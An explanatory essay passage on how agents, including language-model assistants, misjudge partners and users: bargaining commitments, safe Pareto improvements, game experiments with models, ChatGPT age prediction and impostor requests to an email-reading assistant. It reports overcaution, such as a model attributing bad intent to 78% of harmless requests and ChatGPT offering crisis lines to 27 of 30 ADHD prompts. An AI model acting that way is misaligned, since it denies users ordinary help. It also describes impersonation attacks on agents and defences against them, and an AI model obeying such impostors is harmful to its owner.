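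In 2023 they wrote that neither AI systems nor human institutions were transparent enough for this, and they presented it as an ideal to work towards. Neural networks from different developers may be unable to read each other's commitments unless the developers plan for it.

### Commitments that backfire

Conditional disclosure depends on *commitment*, which means making oneself unable to back out, or subject to a penalty for doing so. The ability to commit also has dangers. If a weak B can visibly bind itself to fight whenever A leaves it less than 40, A will leave it 40. B then gets everything it could have gained by posing as resolute, and knowing B's true type no longer helps A.

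A can do the same. If A binds itself to accept no less than 60 and B does too, without knowing about A's commitment, they will fight even if both would have preferred an even split. Clifton points out that better proof and stronger commitments don't solve this, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. One partial answer is a commitment with a fallback, such as "if our demands turn out to be incompatible, we move to a second round of bargaining". Clifton also doubts that small improvements in credibility are always good, since they could encourage more threats and so increase total losses.

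Committing first helps an agent only if the other agent can see the commitment. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that even slight noise in what the second player sees eliminates the advantage of committing first. If A is confident that B hasn't committed itself, it will treat any sign of a commitment as an error and make its usual offer. B then gains nothing by committing, so A's confidence is justified.

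Automatic commitments are especially dangerous if the system has misjudged whom it is facing. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report describes how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted its judgement. The report recommends limiting the kinds of commitment that AI systems may make and keeping people able to intervene where the stakes are high. It also suggests giving AI agents unique identifiers, so that others can look up their past behaviour. Relying on this kind of reputation is safer than making binding threats, though an agent could still build a reputation for carrying out threats.

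### Safe Pareto improvements

The remedies so far aim to reveal a player's type or bind its behaviour. Another approach is to limit the harm when players misjudge each other. A *Pareto improvement* leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to a game that guarantees a Pareto improvement however the players would have played the original. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates the usual difficulty through a choice between letting Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving each of them $5. The better option depends on how they would play Chicken, which may be unknown.

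Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work through a version of Chicken in which each player can dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 8 points and player 2 nothing. Swerving is always better for player 2, so both can expect that player 2 will never concede. But conceding produces more points in total than any other outcome, and an agreement can make use of them. Each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they commit beforehand to what they will do for each pair of answers:

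| Answers (player 1, player 2) | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots: crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 4 |

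Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change when a player does better to dare or to swerve. If each player wrongly expects the other to swerve and both dare, each loses 2 points instead of 9.

The rescaling is essential because A would never agree to replace the fight with a coin toss for the full 100 points. That toss is worth 50 to both types of B, so even a weak B would refuse anything less, and A would lose the safe 60 it could otherwise have had.

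The guarantee assumes that the players can make binding joint commitments, that they never choose an action that is always worse than another, and that they play a rescaled game exactly as they would have played the original. The last assumption is reasonable for ideal players but less certain for people, who may dare more readily once a crash is less serious. In this example, the players must also be able to pay each other freely.

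The players must also know each other's payoffs, which a player may want to hide. If player 2 minds a crash much less than player 1 thinks, the new game isn't an exact rescaling of the real one for player 2, who may then play the two games differently. The method therefore protects players less well when they misjudge each other's payoffs than when they misjudge each other's actions.

Other versions relax some of these requirements. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) uses commitments that the players can verify afterwards, so they don't have to inspect each other's programs in advance. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the players' programs renegotiate whenever their original plans would have clashed, switching to an outcome that is better for both. Clifton also describes *surrogate goals*, where designers build an AI to respond to threats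 against something unimportant exactly as it would to threats against what its overseers value. An extortionist may then threaten the unimportant thing instead, and little is lost if the threat is carried out.

A safe Pareto improvement doesn't always exist. If player 2 can't concede, every outcome except the crash adds up to 6 points, and payments between the players can't improve on that. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the players promise to pay an outsider 24 points if both write "dare", which they can afford because they will no longer really crash. Each still ends up with −9 in that case, so their reasons to dare or swerve stay the same. The outsider pays for this promise, and the players share the payment. If the outsider thinks each player will dare one time in six, the promise is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a point. The players mustn't learn the price until the game is over,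 so that it can't affect how they play.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 to 9 actions per player and found that allowing payments made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. Payments also made it harder for the players to choose among improvements, because a payment that helps one player comes out of the other's gain. The players can end up bargaining over which improvement to adopt, and if they can't agree, they are left with the original game.

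## Language-model agents judging users and other AI systems

Most of the agents discussed so far had a list of types and a probability for each. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually has neither. It takes in text and produces text, so any guess it makes about the other party shows only in its replies. It bases that guess on the other party's wording, any description of them in the prompt, and sometimes a record of their past actions.

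### Expectations from training text

Training still gives a model something like a prior. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on sets of about 12,000 invented articles, policy briefs and forum threads about how people use AI chatbots. The sets covered the same tasks and differed only in the users' main motive. For example, researchers use AI literature reviews to make findings available to the public in one set, and to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders in another.

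The copies then played a trust game. Each copy had $10 and chose how much to send to another player. The amount tripled, and the other player could return some of it. After seeing ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had returned little, the copy trained on exploitative users sent $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. The copy trained on helpful users sent $4.30 to the person and $5.40 to the device. Training on exploitative users may also have made the model nastier in general, since it raised scores on a test of manipulative traits, but general nastiness would not explain the $7.19 it sent when a device decided the return.

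These expectations differ from the beliefs in a type-based method. After three poor exchanges, both copies sent nothing. After ten, the copy trained on helpful users was sending money again, although seven more poor exchanges gave it little reason to. The copies also made different choices when their forecasts were similar. When a chatbot user had a generous record, both copies forecast a return of about $15 for sending the full $10, yet one sent $8.60 and the other $3.70.

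The copy trained on exploitative users also attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. Its stated beliefs about users shifted even when the documents made up only 1% of the training text. AI companies publish reports on how people misuse their chatbots, and Kumar and colleagues expect much of this text to end up in the training data of later models.

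Models can also misjudge people by their writing style. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models match written answers to a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. Claude Fable 5 labelled the boy's answer correctly in 33 of 36 trials, but DeepSeek V4 did so in only 4 of 42, where random guessing would have given about 14. DeepSeek V4 usually chose the woman, apparently because formal, hedged phrasing sounds older. The counts come from one answer by one teenager, so they don't measure how well models judge age in general, but they show that rerunning the same model may only repeat its mistake.

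### Classifying a teammate

*ReCollab* gives a language model a list of possible teammate types, which it normally lacks. The agent plays Overcooked with five types of artificial teammate: one that tends to fill pots, one that fetches plates, one that serves, one that mixes these habits and one with no special habit. For the first 20 of 400 steps, the agent plays the response suited to the teammate with no special habit. GPT-5 then uses a summary of features, such as how long the teammate stood near each station, to pick a type, and the agent keeps to the matching response until the end.

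The basic version gives GPT-5 only this summary and a rubric of the types. The full version adds the five most similar recordings from a labelled collection. Each cell gives the share of teammates classified correctly and the average score:

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantage | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the rubric only | 66%, 103 | 39%, 150 | 35%, 66 |
| GPT-5 with rubric and recordings | 92%, 121 | 77%, 182 | 96%, 146 |
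| PLASTIC | 81%, 119 | 69%, 201 | 58%, 134 |
| Logistic regression | 96%, 130 | 69%, 201 | 81%, 140 |
| Agent told the true type | Not needed, 188 | Not needed, 272 | Not needed, 188 |

Retrieving recordings raised accuracy by between 26 and 61 percentage points, and giving GPT-5 ten recordings instead of one made little difference. But logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did about as well with the same features. Most of the useful information was therefore in the features the researchers had chosen, and extracting it didn't require a language model. The scores also varied a lot between the five runs of each method, so the differences among the best three methods may be noise.

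Correct classification did not guarantee a good score. In Coordination Ring, GPT-5 with recordings identified the type correctly 96% of the time, yet the agent scored 22% less than one that knew the type from the start, even though the 20 steps of watching take up only 5% of the game. The researchers suggest that a period of poor cooperation can be hard to recover from, much as opening moves had lasting effects in the experiments on priors.

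Every teammate in the test belonged to one of the five types, so the results don't show how GPT-5 would label a cook who fits none of them.

### Capable agents that fail in pairs

Agents that can talk to each other might not need to infer so much. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Collaboration Gap* with 32 models and 6-by-6 mazes. Two agents each saw a copy of the maze with about half the squares hidden, and together the copies showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move but could communicate however they liked. Their score was the share of the route they completed.

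Most models could solve at least part of a maze alone, and half of them were nearly perfect with a full map. Almost all did significantly worse when paired with a copy of themselves. About a third also did worse alone when they had to combine the two half-maps, but the drop in pairs was generally larger and affected more models.

One pair of Grok-3 agents failed because one gave coordinates as row and column while the other read them as column and row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the agents had no early sign of the mix-up.

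A good opening message helped most. OpenAI's o3 typically began by defining its coordinates, stating where the start was and asking for the missing squares. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 tended to copy its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the work of two weak agents that then continued without it. When o3 joined later, it helped less the longer the weak agents had talked.

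These were mostly failures to establish what words meant, rather than errors about what kind of agent the partner was. A model paired with its own copy still failed, even though the model itself was the best available stand-in for its partner. Under a broad definition of type, wrongly expecting a partner to read coordinates the same way counts as misjudging its type, because it is a wrong prediction about the partner's behaviour. But one sentence defining the coordinates fixes the problem without any inference about the partner's goals or skill.

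Misjudging a partner may have affected the mixed pairs. The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies of the same model than in mixed pairs, and o3 might have kept to its own style if it had recognised that its partner was weaker. Davidson and colleagues rated the agents' messages for shared understanding and disagreement but did not rate what each agent believed about the other, so the size of this effect is unknown.

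A model can sometimes predict its partner's choice but fail to use the prediction. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments with a game in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones. Prompting the model to predict the other player's choice before making its own significantly improved coordination.

### Humans, other AIs and copies

A prompt often states who the other party is. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested how this affects play in a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, two models receive 10 points each and choose how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by 60% and the models split it equally. Each point contributed therefore returns 0.8 to the contributor, a loss of 0.2, but gives 0.8 to the other model.

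Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told some models to prioritise the common good and others to prioritise their own payoff. The table shows how many more points per round a model gave when it had been told it was playing itself, over 100 games per condition:

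| Model | Both cooperative, original prompts | Both cooperative, reworded prompts | Both selfish, original prompts | Both selfish, reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

With the original prompts, selfish models gave more when told "you are playing yourself", and cooperative models gave less. The increase among selfish models fits the earlier argument that identical copies should cooperate, since a model gets back 1.6 points for each point it gives if its copy gives the same amount. That argument can't explain why the cooperative models gave less.

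Most of the effect disappeared in the second experiment. Long and Teplica had reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasons and stopped repeating the opponent's name every round, so it isn't clear which change was responsible. In a third experiment, four real copies of one model played together. Cooperative copies of Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more when told who they were playing, the reverse of the first result. A designer hoping to improve cooperation by naming the other agents would have to test the exact prompt and group size.

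Many models also play as if AIs reason more carefully than humans. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) used a game won by whoever guesses closest to two thirds of the average guess. A player who expects careful opponents should guess low. Of 28 models, 21 guessed lower against other AIs than against humans, and 20 of those 21 guessed lower still, on average, against AIs described as "like you". The paper treats this as a sign of self-awareness, but a model could have learned from its training text that computers reason better than people.

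People make similar assumptions. Among people who guessed zero against language models in a version of this game, *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that most expected the models to reason their way to zero. Another 36% expected the models to cooperate, although cooperation gains nothing in that game. (These percentages describe only a handful of people.)

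"AI" is too broad to be a useful type. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, according to the survey, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people and forgave occasional betrayals, while Llama 3 exploited any opponent that didn't always cooperate. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites evidence that GPT-4 tends not to forgive even one betrayal. An agent that knows only that it faces a language model therefore can't tell whether its opponent will forgive a betrayal or stop cooperating for good.

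### Estimating a user's age

Chat assistants also have to guess about people, and the most public information is about how they guess age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) announced a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. It uses the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general topics of conversation. If the system predicts that the user is a minor, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age.

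There is little published evidence about errors in OpenAI's age-prediction system. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, with adults stuck with the teenage restrictions. Neither article gives the rate at which adults are misclassified as minors, and OpenAI's help page says only that age prediction "is not perfect".

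The Decoder puts the number of minors using ChatGPT at about 100 million a week, and the service has more than a billion weekly users in total. That suggests a base rate of roughly 10%. Suppose that a lenient setting misses 12% of minors and wrongly restricts 5% of adults, while a strict one misses 4% of minors and restricts 15% of adults. All of these except the 12% are assumptions. Out of 1,000 users, 100 are minors:

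| Setting | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors | Adults as a share of restricted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 12 | 45 | 34% |
| Strict | 4 | 135 | 58% |

The strict setting protects eight more minors and restricts 90 more adults. It is better only if leaving a minor unprotected is more than about 11 times (90/8) as bad as restricting an adult. Because adults outnumber minors nine to one, even a fairly accurate system can restrict more adults than minors.

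The same ratio determines how to treat an account about which nothing is known. If missing a minor is *L* times as bad as restricting an adult, restrictions are worthwhile whenever the chance that the user is a minor exceeds 1/(1 + *L*). With a base rate of 10%, restricting unknown users by default is worthwhile if *L* is above 9. OpenAI's stated policy makes sense if *L* is that high.

An independent test suggests the policy doesn't always work that way. *ChatGPT for Teens*, a 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers wrote about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13. The language model correctly mentioned this age in its replies,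 but the system that applies the restrictions didn't act on it. A week of testing with a few accounts can't establish an error rate, particularly since OpenAI's system also considers long-term patterns of use.

Other ways to estimate age have similar weaknesses. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of children under 13 to models that accept audio. The models judged the children to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. In one case, a software library had silently garbled the recordings, and the model placed children aged 5 to 10 in their thirties and forties, with invented explanations. They conclude that developers should test the whole system, not just the model.

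People also find it hard to tell from a written conversation whether a speaker is a minor. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026), 50 adults who tried were right 72.6% of the time on a deliberately difficult set and only 54.8% on borderline cases. A system must also recognise when a conversation calls for an age estimate, because even a good classifier does not help if it is never run.

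### Mistaken authority

A language-model agent that reads email, web pages and documents also has to decide whose instructions to follow. It receives all of this as text, and a stranger's text can look just like its owner's. Judging the stranger's character accurately isn't enough, because someone can be honest, friendly and predictable and still have no right to tell the agent what to do.

For example, a company's assistant receives a message from someone who says they work in the finance department and need the salary list. Suppose that 99% of such messages are genuine, that helping a real colleague is worth 1 point and that sending the list to an impostor loses 500. Complying then scores

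0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 500 = −4.01.

The assistant would need to be more than 99.8% sure for complying to be worthwhile. A convincing tone can't justify that much confidence, because an impostor can write just as well. If confirming the request through the company's directory takes 0.1 points' worth of time and always exposes impostors, checking first scores 0.89.

Designers can build this into the system by making authority depend on a message's source. The agent treats messages from the owner's authenticated account as instructions and everything else as information. The drawback is that a genuine colleague has to wait for the owner's approval. Designers can also prevent the agent from taking the most harmful actions, or require a person to confirm them.

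Models sometimes mistake an automatic message for one from a person and read intentions into it, even when no one is trying to deceive them. In Long and Teplica's first experiment, software repeated the rules before every round. In rare cases, Claude Sonnet 4 attributed this to "the human" and wondered whether the human wanted it to reconsider its strategy.

### Proof of identity and its price

Authentication is stronger than inference because it doesn't depend on how someone writes. An adult whom ChatGPT has wrongly restricted as a minor can send a selfie or government ID to Persona, an outside company. This can separate minors from adults because a minor will find it harder to produce an adult's ID and matching face than to type a false birthday.

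Suppose two thirds of the 135 adults restricted under the strict setting verify their age, and no minors pass the check. That leaves 45 adults wrongly restricted, the same number as under the lenient setting without verification, and 4 minors treated as adults instead of the lenient setting's 12. But 90 in every 1,000 users have had to hand over a picture of their face or an ID, which is 90 million people if there are a billion users. When OpenAI announced the plan, it called ID checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthy tradeoff, as quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

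A system can reduce this drawback by passing on only the fact it needs. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimate of the person's age. Users still have to trust both companies, and some adults will accept the restrictions instead.

AI agents can prove their identity with a digital signature, which shows that a message came from whoever holds a particular secret key. This could stop a stranger from posing as the owner's agent, but it doesn't show that the agent has permission for what it asks or that it will behave as it did last month. During Stewart and colleagues' experiments, a provider replaced the model behind one of the services they were using, and the replacement refused nearly every question about age. An agent that relied on the service's name would have identified the service correctly but misjudged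 its type. Signatures therefore need to cover the model's version and permissions as well. A permanent identifier also makes it easier to trace everything a person's agents do, which is useful after an accident but further reduces privacy.

### Disclosure

An AI can also say that it is an AI. People need this because they often can't tell from conversation. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs developed shared descriptions during a game. Only 12% of people thought that an ordinary GPT-5 partner was human. When the researchers told GPT-5 to keep its messages short and use analogies, 59% thought it was human, compared with 84% for real human partners.

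The romance-scam study *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) had people chat for a week with a human and with an AI that concealed what it was. They trusted the AI more. When told that one partner was an AI, 20 of 22 people correctly identified it, but they had already come to trust it. Disclosure would have to come at the start, and scammers have every reason to omit it, so voluntary disclosure mostly helps people who are dealing with honest operators.

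Honest operators may lose little by disclosing that their agent is an AI. In an experiment with 234 people, *Playing Against the Machine* found that when players could talk, people cooperated with a GPT-5.2 chatbot no less than with other people. The effect of disclosure between AI systems is less predictable, since the effect of a label varied so much in Long and Teplica's experiments. An AI system told that it is dealing with another AI must also still work out what kind of AI it is.

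### Questions and safe defaults

When both sides want to understand each other, a clarifying question is often the easiest protection. Asking "row first or column first?" would have prevented the misunderstanding between the two Grok-3 agents. Such questions work best at the start, before a misunderstanding has shaped the rest of the conversation, and training with varied partners might teach agents to ask them. But asking about age or authority only produces another unverified claim.

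Questions also matter when a user may be in danger. Before OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, almost all of ChatGPT's replies to prompts that warranted crisis support contained at least one question, often to check whether the person was safe. Common Sense Media found that only 13% did afterwards. The share of these replies that named a crisis hotline also fell, from 33% to 23%, though the share that encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The new version isn't necessarily the cause, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the tests. Correctly identifying a user as a teenager is only useful if the response is then better for that teenager.

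The remaining option is to give a reply that is acceptable whoever the user is, much like edging forward in the merging car. If someone asks how little they can eat before a competition, the assistant can explain the dangers, decline to give a minimum number of calories and suggest a doctor. This suits a 13-year-old and most adults, though it mildly inconveniences an athlete who already has medical supervision. The assistant doesn't have to guess the user's age or intentions, so a suspicious prior like the one in Kumar and colleagues' experiment does less harm.

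Cautious defaults lose value when an assistant overuses them. Common Sense Media's experts judged that none of its 30 prompts about ADHD called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one in response to 27 of them. A teenager who sees the same advice with every answer may stop reading it and miss it when they need it.

For some requests, no single reply suits everyone. An adult who wants erotic fiction has no use for a version fit for a child, but an assistant that writes erotic fiction for everyone who asks will sometimes write it for children. Proof of age is worth the loss of privacy for such requests. Asking for it only then would spare the many users who want help with a recipe or a spreadsheet, where the best answer is much the same at any age.
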